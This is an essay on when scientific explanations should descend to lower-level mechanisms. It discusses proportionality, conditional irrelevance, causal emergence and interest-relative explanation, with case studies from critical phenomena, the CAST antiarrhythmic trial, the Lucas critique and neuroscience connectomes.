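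Suppose the trainer has eight cards of different shades, four of them red, and uses them equally often. Without seeing the card, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether the pigeon will peck. Learning either RED or SHADE removes all of it, so I is one bit for both. The joint uncertainty is one bit for RED and PECK but three bits for SHADE and PECK, because there are eight shades. RED therefore scores 1 for proportionality and SHADE scores one third. The higher score reflects only the smaller number of distinctions in RED, which gives us no more information about pecking than SHADE does. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes are autonomous. They find it more informative to ask about specificity, which concerns how precisely a cause controls its effect. (This is a different idea from Blanchard's principle of the same name.)

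### When lower-level detail makes no further difference

Woodward thinks we should ask a more modest question, which is when an upper-level explanation loses nothing by omitting the details. His answer is conditional irrelevance. Let U be an upper-level variable, L a lower-level one and E the effect. L is irrelevant to E conditional on U if

- changing U can change E,
- changing L can change E, and
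- once U is fixed, any change in L that is compatible with that value of U leaves E unchanged.

In the pigeon's case, U is RED and L is SHADE. Changing the shade can stop the pecking, but only if the card is no longer red. If we swap scarlet for crimson, the card is still red and the pigeon still pecks, so we can leave the shade out of the explanation.

Conditional irrelevance is stronger than multiple realisation. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) discusses, for another purpose, an example that shows the difference. High levels of low-density cholesterol are a major risk factor for heart disease, while high levels of high-density cholesterol are largely harmless. Many different mixtures of the two add up to the same total, so total cholesterol is multiply realised. But even with the total fixed, the mixture affects the risk of heart disease, so it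 is not conditionally irrelevant.

Whether the details are irrelevant depends partly on the effect being explained. If the pigeon pecked harder at scarlet than at crimson, the shade would matter to the force of the peck but not to whether it pecked. It also depends on what the world is like. For a gas at a given temperature, pressure and volume, almost every arrangement of the molecules leads to the same large-scale behaviour. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff remarked in 1999 that if nature were not like this, we would need to model quarks to model a bulldozer. Where conditional irrelevance fails badly, we may have no usable upper-level explanation.

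The condition can also hold in part. Robertson (2021) builds on Woodward's account in *Autonomy generalised* to argue that autonomy comes in degrees, with some lower-level details mattering and others not. So a psychologist may be able to ignore the chemistry of individual ion channels but still need to know which region of a patient's brain is damaged.

Unlike a general preference for simplicity, conditional irrelevance can be tested experimentally. Experimenters can hold the upper-level variable fixed, vary the lower-level details and see whether the effect changes. Causal abstraction, a method for checking high-level descriptions of neural networks, relies on a similar idea. But the test can only assess an upper-level variable that someone has already proposed, and nobody can try every lower-level variation in a large system. More than one variable may also pass. For example, a variable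 that divides the red cards into light and dark reds would pass because it loses nothing, even though the division is unnecessary.

### Invariance and stability

If several descriptions pass, we might choose the one that holds under the widest range of changes. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) argued that every successful explanation relies on a generalisation that is invariant under certain kinds of change. In 2003 he and Christopher Hitchcock used this idea to define explanatory depth. On their definition, a generalisation is deeper if it holds under a wider range of interventions on its own variables, which lets us answer more questions about what would have happened under other conditions.

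The gas law pV = nRT holds roughly if we compress a gas at ordinary pressures, but fails at very high ones, because real molecules take up space and attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both:

(p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a represents the attraction between molecules and b the space they take up. Both depend on the gas. The equation holds over a wider range of conditions than pV = nRT, so it is deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, although it still describes the gas by its pressure, volume and temperature. An explanation can therefore be deeper in this sense without describing smaller parts.

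A generalisation is more stable the more widely it holds across background conditions, meaning anything it doesn't mention. Blanchard and colleagues borrow an example from Woodward in which Mary, who has a gene that makes people take risks, goes bungee-jumping. The claim that the gene causes bungee-jumping holds only for people who can afford it and live near somewhere that offers it. The claim that the gene causes risk-taking holds much more widely, because it also covers people who drive recklessly. Stability therefore favours the coarser description here, but it favours the finer one in the cholesterol case, because "high cholesterol causes heart disease" fails when the cholesterol is high-density.

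Blanchard and colleagues argue that breadth and guidance are different virtues. The claim about risk-taking has breadth, since it holds in every circumstance where the claim about bungee-jumping does, and in others. The claim about low-density cholesterol has no more breadth than the claim about cholesterol, because cholesterol causes heart disease only when the low-density kind is present. It has guidance instead, because it states a condition that the vaguer claim leaves out. The gene example also changes the effect from bungee-jumping to risk-taking in general, so the more stable claim doesn't explain why Mary chose bungee-jumping rather than reckless driving.

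Franklin-Hall argues that a variable can have both coverage and stability and still tell us almost nothing about what happened. Stability does favour RED over FULL, because the link from red to pecking needs only light and a working pathway from the eye, while the link from FULL to pecking also needs the conditions for tickling and feeding to work. Trading coverage against stability might therefore lead us to choose RED. But she constructs another variable, which is 1 in every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck, including the light and the nerves. Its link to pecking needs no further background conditions, so nothing in the background can break it. It also covers every possibility and satisfies Woodward's original clauses. Blanchard's Specificity would remove the circumstances that did not occur, but would leave the list of background conditions that held.

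Franklin-Hall concludes that we need a further limit on which variables to allow. One option is to allow only variables that correspond to natural divisions in the world, but it is unclear how to identify these except by copying the categories scientists already use. John Campbell suggests preferring variables we can currently manipulate. On that view, a psychological explanation of someone's behaviour may be better than a neural one because it is easier to talk to a person than to adjust her neurons.

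### Removing detail until the effect no longer follows

In his 2008 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens proposes a procedure that starts from a detailed causal model that entails the event, rather than from a list of rival variables. We remove parts of the model, or make them less specific, as long as it still entails the event. The parts that remain are the ones that made a difference to the event. The derivation has to follow the causal process, so a model that derives a storm from a barometer reading does not qualify.

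The full model of how Suzy broke the window might include the day she threw the rock, a Tuesday, and its speed, 3.8 metres per second. If we remove the day and replace the exact speed with "faster than 3 metres per second", it still follows that the window broke. If we remove the speed altogether, this no longer follows, because the rock might only have tapped the glass. The procedure therefore leaves us with the threshold, which nobody had to suggest beforehand.

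But we can also loosen a model by adding alternatives. "Suzy threw a rock faster than 3 metres per second, or a bomb went off nearby" still entails that the window broke. Blanchard notes that removing whatever is unnecessary will lead to FULL in the pigeon's case. Strevens blocks this with a condition he calls cohesion, which requires the different ways the model could be true to be causally similar and to form a continuous range. Rocks thrown at 4 and 5 metres per second break a window by much the same process, and there are speeds in between. The model with the bomb covers two quite different processes with nothing in between, so we have loosened it too far.

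This is a plausible stopping point, but it is hard to apply exactly. Causal similarity comes in degrees, and we need a way to measure it before we can tell whether a set of processes forms a continuous range. A strict standard would rule out explanations that many people accept, including any that cite payment, because payments vary so much physically, as Fodor pointed out. A looser standard that allows payments may also allow some of the lists that Strevens wants to exclude.

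### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed a numerical rule with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. It uses effective information, which measures how much we learn about a system's next state from setting its present one, when we set each possible state equally often. This measure has the same form as Gebharter and Eronen's I, but with all causes equally frequent. If merging some of the states raises effective information, Hoel says that the system shows causal emergence. He takes the description with the highest effective information to be the most informative about causes.

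Imagine a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three states at random, possibly the one it is already in. If it starts in state 4, it stays there.

1. We set each state a quarter of the time. The next state is then 4 a quarter of the time, and each of the others ¾ × ⅓ = ¼ of the time. Our uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
2. If we know that we set state 1, 2 or 3, three next states are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. If we know that we set state 4, none is left. The average is ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits.
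3. Effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

We can now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B. Each state then always leads to itself. If we set the system to A and B equally often, we have one bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing which one we set removes all of it. Effective information therefore rises from 0.81 bits to 1 bit.

The two calculations use different experiments, however. Setting each of the four original states equally often puts the system in A three quarters of the time, whereas the calculation for the merged system puts it there half the time. If we set A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, the merged system also gives

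−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits.

Conversely, if we set states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time, the unmerged system gives 1 bit. The whole advantage of merging comes from changing how often we set each state. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee argued in 2022 that the equal frequencies in Hoel's measure are not part of the causal system he wants to describe.

Using equal frequencies also brings back the variables problem, because what counts as equal depends on how we divided the states in the first place. Suppose state 4 turns out to be three states, and the system moves among them at random. There are now six states, and setting them equally often gives log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit. The finer description raises the number by exactly as much as merging did, though the system is the same.

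Hoel uses equal frequencies for the same reason that experimenters assign treatments at random, which is to find out what each one can do regardless of how often people take it. In 2017 he also compared causal emergence with the capacity of a communication channel, which is the most information the channel can carry under the best choice of inputs. On this view, a good coarse description makes better use of that capacity. But the capacity of the four-state system is 1 bit whether or not we merge any states. Gebharter and Eronen instead use the frequencies with which the causes actually occur. In the four-state system, those frequencies depend entirely on the starting state, because the system can never move between state 4 and the other three.

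In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel compares a series of increasingly coarse descriptions of a system and credits each scale with what it adds to the causal account, rather than looking for a single best scale as he did before. This approach better suits systems whose behaviour depends on several scales at once. But if a measure averages over possible causes, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

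In the four-state case, we can justify merging states 1, 2 and 3 into A without any weights. Once we know the system is in A, knowing which of the three states it is in doesn't change the probabilities of what it does next. This is conditional irrelevance, applied to probabilities rather than to a definite outcome, and it holds however often we set each state.

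## Does the right level depend on what the explanation is for?

We have to choose an effect to explain before we can use conditional irrelevance to decide which details to drop. Some philosophers conclude that the right level depends on what the person asking wants to know and what they will do with the answer.

### Explanations as answers to questions

In "Empiricism and Scientific Methodology" and the following chapter of *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that a question's wording seldom determines its meaning. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam and not someone else, why the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it and didn't hand it back to Eve. His hunger explains why he didn't hand it back, but not why he chose an apple. Van Fraassen calls the alternatives the questioner has in mind the contrast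 class.

Sometimes a question has an answer with one contrast class but not with another. Paresis is a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers do not, we can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But van Fraassen holds that if everyone at the son's country club has had untreated syphilis, the question of why he is the only member with paresis has no answer.

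People also want different kinds of answer. A father who asks why the porch light is on usually wants an answer like "We're expecting company." But if he and his son are rewiring the house and he is afraid of a short circuit, he wants to hear that the current is reaching the bulb through the switch. Van Fraassen uses the term "relevance relation" for the kind of connection the questioner wants. This helps explain why a doctor and a mechanic can give different explanations of the same road death, both of them scientific.

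Van Fraassen concludes that there is no complete explanation of the crash that includes both the doctor's and the mechanic's explanations as parts. An all-knowing being would have the information to answer any question about the crash, but would have no explanation until it took an interest in some aspect of it. David Lewis held the opposite view, that the explanation of an event is the whole truth about its causal history, and that people tell one another parts of it. Craver and Kaplan's position is between these views, since their "Salmon-complete" explanation is relative to a contrast but not to anyone's interests.

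Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, argues that what an explanation should include depends on the researcher's interests as well as on the contrast being explained. Vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for bats that have not. Suppose two biologists both ask why the bats share food selectively rather than not at all. One is interested in natural selection, and explains that a bat that fails to feed may starve, so bats do better if they share and others later share with them. The other is interested in how the habit spreads through the population, and wants to know whether young bats inherit it genetically or learn it from the bats that raise them. The first biologist models the costs and benefits of sharing in detail and assumes that offspring somehow acquire the habit. The second models in detail how offspring acquire the habit, and represents the whole advantage of sharing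 by a single number.

Potochnik adds that an explanation combining the two would be worse for both biologists, because readers would wrongly infer from the details of inheritance that the advantage of sharing depends on them. This seems too strong, since a careful writer could include both and say which depends on which. But the example shows that two people who ask the same question, in the same words and with the same contrast, can have good reasons to put the detail in different places.

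Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to formalize these ideas. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) argue in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* that the qualities philosophers value in explanations follow from a theory of conversation.

### Does this make explanation subjective?

Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that if our interests decide what counts as an explanation, any fact could explain any other. Their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, is a relation of "astral influence" between the time of a person's death and the positions of the stars and planets at that moment. The formal part of van Fraassen's theory allows someone to ask for an answer of this kind, and the planets would then explain the death.

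Van Fraassen does require that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", which rules out astrology. Kitcher and Salmon reply that any requirement strong enough to do this commits him to a view he rejects, that theories can have an objective merit besides fitting what we observe. The requirement also helps little when scientists agree that a model is accurate but disagree about whether it explains anything, as they did over the Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

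Van Fraassen uses a story to argue that interests can even reverse the direction of an explanation. The height of a tower explains the length of its shadow. But in the story, a housemaid tells a guest that the owner built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. In that context, the shadow seems to explain the height. Van Fraassen's critics reply that the owner's wish for a long shadow explains the height, and that he had this wish before the tower existed. The guest is now curious about the owner instead of the sun, but the direction of causation hasn't changed.

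The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which our interests might matter to explanation. They obviously affect which questions we ask, and traditional theories of explanation can accept this. A separate claim is that they also affect whether a given answer explains a fully specified effect. Potochnik herself says that the facts do not change with our interests. Whether bats learn to share, for example, does not depend on whether a biologist chooses to ask how they acquire the habit.

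In *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, Wayne attributes to Woodward the view that a fully specified question has exactly one correct explanation, and argues that this view takes too little account of a field's goals. Physicists have two ways to model the gravitational waves from a pair of black holes spiralling together. The older method applies approximations to Einstein's equations in a near zone and a far zone, and matches the results at the boundary. The newer method, from 2006, borrows techniques from quantum physics and uses point particles with properties that are impossible in Einstein's theory. Wayne once argued that only the older models explain the waves. He now thinks that physicists who value a unified understanding of many systems may reasonably count the newer ones as explanations too.

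To avoid the conclusion that anything goes, Wayne counts only the established aims of science, such as prediction, intervention and understanding. Wayne also requires that an explanation be consistent with the mathematics and evidence of the accepted theory, and that its content serve the aim. It is unclear whether models with impossible particles are consistent in this way. But we don't have to settle that to choose a level, because once someone has fixed the effect, the contrast and the purpose, the world determines which details matter.

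### Physics: why fluids and magnets behave alike

If we heat water and its vapour together in a sealed vessel under enough pressure, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser. At about 374°C and 218 atmospheres the difference disappears. Physicists call this the critical point. Just below it, the difference in density is proportional to

(T_c − T)^0.326,

where T is the temperature and T_c its value at the critical point. Moving eight times closer to T_c therefore roughly halves the difference. Carbon dioxide and xenon have other critical temperatures but the same exponent. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim plotted measurements of eight fluids, from neon to methane, and found that they lay close to a single curve with an exponent of about one third.

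Some magnets have this exponent too. In these magnets, each atom acts like a small arrow that can point only up or down. As the magnet warms to a critical temperature, its magnetisation shrinks to zero with the exponent 0.326. Physicists call this agreement between very different materials universality. The forces between water molecules can't explain this agreement, because magnets don't have those forces.

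Kenneth Wilson explained universality in the early 1970s with renormalisation, developing an idea of Leo Kadanoff's. A simple version works as follows:

1. Represent the magnet as a three-dimensional grid of arrows, with numbers for how strongly they influence one another. For a fluid, an arrow pointing up stands for a small cell that contains a molecule, and an arrow pointing down for an empty one.
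2. Divide the grid into blocks of two by two by two. Replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of the eight do, and toss a coin if there is a tie.
3. Shrink the new grid to the old spacing, and work out what influences between the new arrows would produce the same large-scale pattern.
4. Repeat.

At the critical temperature, patches of matching arrows come in every size, so the grid looks much the same from one round to the next, and the influences settle at fixed values. Fluids and up-down magnets start with different influences but end at the same values. Near these values, each round multiplies any remaining difference by a constant, which is less than one for nearly all the microscopic details. Even the slowest of these to fade loses a little under half its size each round, so only about 0.3 per cent of it is left after ten rounds.

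Temperature behaves differently, because any distance from T_c roughly triples in each round. Each round also halves the width of the patches, measured in grid steps. If we start three times closer to T_c, we need one more round to reach the same state, so the patches must have been twice as wide at the start. Their width therefore grows as the distance from T_c to the power −log 2/log 3, or about −0.63. This is one of the shared exponents, and experiments on fluids and magnets agree with it. To get 0.326, physicists must also work out how fast the effect of a magnetic field grows.

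The number of dimensions the system has and the directions its arrows can point still matter. The exponent for the magnetisation is about 0.37 if the arrows can point in any direction, but 0.125 if they lie in a flat sheet and can point only up or down.

The forces between molecules do matter if we ask why carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 31°C and water at 374°C. An engineer who uses carbon dioxide near its critical point to decaffeinate coffee needs to know that temperature and has little use for the critical exponent. So the purpose determines which question to ask. But the forces are irrelevant to the exponent whatever the purpose, because that irrelevance is a result of the calculation.

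### Medicine: a plausible mechanism and a fatal treatment

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. An extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the reasonable expectation that they would save lives.

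The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation. Its investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. They first tried the drugs on each patient, and went on only with those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then assigned these patients at random to go on taking the drug or to take a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. After ten months on average, Debra Echt and her colleagues reported in 1991, the deaths were as follows:

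| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. The organisers had stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, and continued with a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

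The drugs suppressed the extra beats by blocking sodium channels, which also slows the impulse that travels through the heart muscle. In muscle that a heart attack has damaged, a slower impulse can circle back and set off the tissue behind it again, and this may be how the drugs killed people. A heart may have few extra beats because it is healthy or because a drug has slowed its impulses, and these hearts are not equally safe. Woodward calls a manipulation ambiguous when its effect depends on how the lower level brings about the upper-level change, and reducing the extra beats was ambiguous in this sense.

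More knowledge of the mechanism might have made doctors more suspicious, but they would probably still have needed the trial to find out whether the drugs would prevent more deaths than they caused. Similarly, since 1962, US law has required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not how it works. The Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and the drug's label still describes its mechanism as unknown.

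Mechanisms become more useful when doctors want to apply a result to patients unlike those in the trials. Codeine relieves pain mainly because a liver enzyme converts some of it into morphine. Some people inherit extra copies of the gene for this enzyme and make morphine much faster than others. Several children died after taking ordinary doses following tonsil removal, and in 2013 the FDA warned doctors not to give codeine to children after this operation. Knowing about the enzyme lets doctors work out which patients are in danger, which they could not do from an average result in adults.

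The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism works the same way in new patients, we seem to need the knowledge of those patients that we hoped to do without. Steel's solution is to compare the two groups only at the steps where they are likely to differ, such as the enzyme in the codeine case. Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson warned in 2013 that researchers often don't know a mechanism well enough to do this. The doctors who prescribed encainide, for example, overestimated how well they understood the mechanism they were relying on.

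### Economics: a regularity that policy destroys

Suppose that unemployment in some country, in per cent, obeys this equation:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment because, for example, firms see their prices rise faster than the wages they have agreed to pay, and so take on more workers. For years inflation has stayed near 2 per cent and everyone has expected 2 per cent. An economist who has no data on expectations notices that in years when inflation was a point higher, unemployment was half a point lower. She fits the equation

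unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation,

which matches the past perfectly. According to this equation, 4 per cent inflation would keep unemployment at 4 per cent for good.

If the central bank tries this, unemployment falls at first, to 5 − 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 4. Then people come to expect 4 per cent inflation and agree wages accordingly, and unemployment returns to 5 − 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 5, but with higher inflation than before. To keep unemployment at 4 per cent, the bank would have to keep inflation two points above whatever people expected, so inflation would have to go on rising, to 6 per cent, then 8, and so on.

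Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps made this argument about inflation in the late 1960s, and in 1976 Robert Lucas turned it into a general criticism of how economists evaluated policies. The numbers in their equations depended on how people made decisions under the existing policy, so a new policy would change the numbers. Lucas wanted economists to model the decisions themselves, starting from things that policy does not alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Events seemed to support him. In the United States, unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent in 1969 to 8.5 per cent in 1975, while inflation rose from about 5.5 per cent to about 9 per cent. The price of oil also rose sharply over that period, so these figures do not isolate the effect of expectations.

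Lucas's argument is a reason to take explanations down to the level of people's decisions. Other economists have argued against going deeper than necessary. In a 1953 essay, Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. We can predict where a tree's leaves will grow densest by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, though leaves don't seek anything. Similarly, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls.

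Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made a related argument in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argued that evidence from brain scans cannot refute economic theories, because those theories make claims about what people choose, not about how the brain produces those choices. This is right about theories that already predict the choices we care about. But it gives no reason to expect those theories to keep predicting well when circumstances change, and we could in principle learn from a fact about the brain when they will not.

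Daniel Hausman replied to Friedman in a similar way, by comparing a theory to a used car. We can learn from a record of past journeys how the car performed on them, but we look under the hood to judge how it will perform on roads where nobody has driven it. In the inflation example, the economist's model fit past inflation perfectly but was about to fail.

But going deeper has not clearly given economists more reliable models. After Lucas, many of them built models of the whole economy in which households and firms plan ahead. In 2007, Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters found that a model of this kind could forecast US data about as well as purely statistical ones. But in 2003, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested how well models held up through changes in US monetary policy and found that, contrary to what Lucas's argument would lead us to expect, some models with forward-looking behavior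 were less stable than models without it.

Part of the trouble may be that many of these models use a single household to represent everyone. Alan Kirman pointed out in 1992 that the combined behaviour of many different people need not look like the behaviour of any one person. A single-household model describes the whole economy in the language of individual choice, so it is not really at a lower level. More recent models include households with different incomes and savings, but economists still disagree about how much this has improved them.

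### When to go deeper

These cases suggest a rule: go deeper when the interventions we plan, or the new conditions we expect, would break the upper-level regularity.

The right level depends on what the explanation is for. We use an explanation to work out what would happen if we changed something or if circumstances were different, and the purpose determines which changes and circumstances it has to cover. A higher-level regularity gives the right answers as long as further details make no difference to the effect and the regularity is stable in the conditions where we use it. If it holds in every case the purpose covers, more detail would not change anything we decide to do. We may learn from a deeper explanation where and why it fails if it doesn't hold in some of them.

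We can also use the rule to decide where to stop, which the mechanists found hard to do. We can stop once we reach regularities that will hold under the changes we have in mind. The central bank needs to know about expectations but not about neurons, unless its policy would change how neurons give rise to expectations. A lower level can be important even if we can leave it out. Robertson notes that atoms would not be stable if matter obeyed classical instead of quantum physics, so in one sense all of ecology depends on quantum mechanics. But ecologists can leave quantum mechanics out of their explanations, because their interventions won't change which physics matter obeys.

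The arrhythmia trial shows that the rule needs a correction. The drugs broke an upper-level regularity, the link between extra beats and death. Under the rule, doctors should then have looked for a deeper explanation, but a direct test of whether the drugs prevented deaths protected later patients. So when an intervention may break a regularity, we can either look for a deeper explanation or test the intervention. Testing is usually better if we have one treatment and can run a trial. A deeper explanation is worth more when there are too many situations to test, or when a failed test would do too much harm, as may be true of some AI systems.

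We also may not know whether a regularity will break until we understand what produces it, which is Steel's circle again. But a rough idea of the mechanism is often enough to make us suspect that it might break. The economist didn't need a theory of the mind to wonder whether people would go on expecting 2 per cent inflation after years of 4 per cent. If she then built a deeper model, it might be no more stable than the equation it replaced, as Estrella and Fuhrer's result shows, so she would have to test it under changed conditions too.

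The rule is least helpful when nobody has a particular intervention in mind. Van Fraassen discusses an objection from Paul Feyerabend, who pointed out that physicists developed the kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules, when thermodynamics seemed entirely adequate without it. Our rule would have given them no reason to develop it. Yet in 1860 James Clerk Maxwell used the kinetic theory to predict that the friction within a gas hardly depends on its density, which surprised him, and his own experiments later confirmed it. Van Fraassen replies that scientists always have some reason to doubt that their present theories fit all the facts, and that looking for explanations is a good way to find better ones. This is a good reason to be curious, but it applies equally to every theory and every level, so a field can't use it to decide which regularities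 to explain first.

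## What degree of mechanism has neuroscience aimed for?

Neuroscientists seek explanations in order to treat diseases, predict what an animal will do, or learn what procedure a brain follows when it recognises a face. No single purpose can therefore set the level of explanation for the whole field. Neuroscientists have argued for at least four levels: molecules, circuits of individual cells, the joint activity of large groups of cells, and behaviour.

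### From molecules straight to behaviour

CREB is a protein that helps switch on genes. In 1994, Alcino Silva and his colleagues studied mice that lacked its main forms. The mice learned to fear a place where they had received a shock and froze there soon afterwards, but much less the next day. Later, Sheena Josselyn's laboratory raised the amount of CREB in a random minority of cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. These cells were more likely than their neighbours to become part of a new memory. When the researchers killed these cells after training, the mice lost the fear, but killing a similar number of other cells did not have this effect.

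In *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, Bickle (2021) uses this research to defend his "ruthless reductionism" against the mechanists. On this view, researchers explain a behaviour by changing a molecule and tracking the effect on the behaviour. Higher-level descriptions help them find the right molecule but are not part of the finished explanation. Bickle and his co-authors (2022) later proposed a "levels-less" picture of the organism, partly to escape the long dispute over reduction.

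This approach has practical advantages because drugs act on molecules. But cells throughout the body contain CREB, so its effect on a fear memory depends on which cells it acts in and what those cells connect to. Ruthless reductionists make an exception for anatomy, so their explanation still includes much of the circuit. The CREB experiments also don't explain how the mouse recognises the place or why it freezes instead of running away.

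### Behaviour first

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue that neuroscientists too often treat the result of an intervention as an explanation. If silencing a circuit stops a behaviour, they tend to write that the circuit "mediates" or "underlies" it, which only restates the result. In Parkinson's disease, for example, the loss of dopamine slows movement, and medication that raises dopamine partly reverses this. But these facts do not explain why patients move slowly. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that the patients had lost some of their implicit motivation to move fast. Researchers then designed similar experiments for mice and found cells whose activity varied with the vigour of a movement. Suppressing these cells made the movements less vigorous.

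Krakauer and colleagues' best example is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed a procedure that could turn this delay into a direction:

1. Fibres from both ears run to a row of cells, and each cell responds most strongly when signals from the two ears arrive together.
2. The lengths of the fibres differ along the row. At one cell, for instance, the signal from the left ear takes 50 microseconds longer to arrive than the signal from the right.
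3. That cell responds most when the sound reached the left ear 50 microseconds early, so the position of the most active cell indicates the direction.

Physiologists later found much of this arrangement in the owl. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that the physiologists would have recognised it without Jeffress's theory, however many cells they had recorded. They conclude that researchers should usually analyse the behaviour before studying the neurons.

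The owl evidence supports this conclusion, but gerbils complicate it. They locate sounds by a different procedure, which seems to compare the overall activity of two large groups of cells. Knowing that both animals can locate sounds isn't enough to reveal this difference. Behavioural work can narrow down the possible procedures, and may be the best place to start, but researchers had to look inside the two brains to find out which procedure each animal used.

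### Single cells or whole populations?

Researchers who agree on the behaviour can disagree about what in the brain explains it. Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by tracing how one nerve cell excites or inhibits the next, and many neuroscientists hope to explain thought in the same way. Others follow John Hopfield, who showed in 1982 how a network can store memories as stable patterns of activity across all its units. They explain thought by the state of a whole population of cells, and use the individual cells and connections to explain how the population reaches that state.

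The two approaches give different accounts of how a monkey decides which way a cloud of flickering dots is moving. On Sherrington's approach, cells in a visual area called MT respond to motion in particular directions. They pass signals to cells in another area, LIP, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold, and the monkey then looks left or right. But many LIP cells do not show this gradual build-up individually, although it appears in their combined activity. In 2016, Leor Katz and his colleagues found that temporarily silencing MT badly impaired the monkeys' decisions, while temporarily silencing LIP had little effect. So even a cell whose activity closely follows the accumulating evidence may not be needed for the decision.

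Researchers describe a population of cells as a point, with each cell's firing rate as one coordinate. If two cells fire at 10 and 40 spikes a second, the population is at (10, 40), and with 500 cells the point has 500 coordinates. The number of independent ways the population's activity can vary affects what it can distinguish. Suppose that cell A fires when one picture appears, cell B fires when another appears, and the animal must respond when it sees exactly one of them. A cell that compares a weighted sum of the signals from A and B with a threshold cannot pick out these cases. But if a third cell, C, fires only when both pictures appear, and we count firing as 1 and silence as 0, the sum A + B − 2C is 1 when there is exactly one picture and 0 otherwise. In recordings from monkeys doing a memory task, population activity varied in fewer independent ways on the trials they got wrong.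 This reduction, which is a property of the population and not of any single cell, helps to explain the errors.

Followers of Sherrington can reply that cells and connections still produce the population's activity, as C does in this example. We can use conditional irrelevance to test this disagreement experimentally. If researchers could hold the population's overall state fixed while changing which cells produced it, and the animal behaved just as before, they could leave the cells' identities out of the explanation. If its behaviour changed, they would need to include at least some of the wiring.

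### What wiring diagrams have delivered

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published a connectome, a map of the connections between these neurons, which they had traced through electron microscope images of thin slices of the worm. The map included about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one cell releases a chemical that acts on another.

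The map is useful for predicting which cells matter for a behaviour. In 2017, Gang Yan and his colleagues used it to predict which neurons the worm needs to control its muscles. One was PDB, a neuron whose function nobody knew. When they killed it with a laser, the worms made abnormal bends. As they also predicted, killing the motor neurons DD4 or DD5 affected the worm's movement, while killing DD2 or DD3, which belong to the same class, did not.

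But the map has been a poor guide to how activity spreads. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The results differed from the predictions of models based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel to cells they have no synapse with. The anatomy also doesn't show the strength of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell. Krakauer and colleagues cite the worm as a case in which we know every connection but still have a frustratingly incomplete understanding of how it produces its behaviour.

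In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned it into a working model. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total, which decays over time, reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on which chemical the sending cell probably releases. All the neurons have the same electrical properties, and the researchers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse. When they activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and several that a fly needs to extend its mouthparts. They also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger this movement, and tested the predictions by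 activating the same neurons in real flies with light.

This is a notable success for a model that leaves out almost everything about each cell, but feeding begins with a fairly direct path from taste to movement. The model is less suited to behaviours that depend on hunger or on the brain's own continuing activity, because its neurons are silent without input and it omits the chemicals that spread outside synapses.

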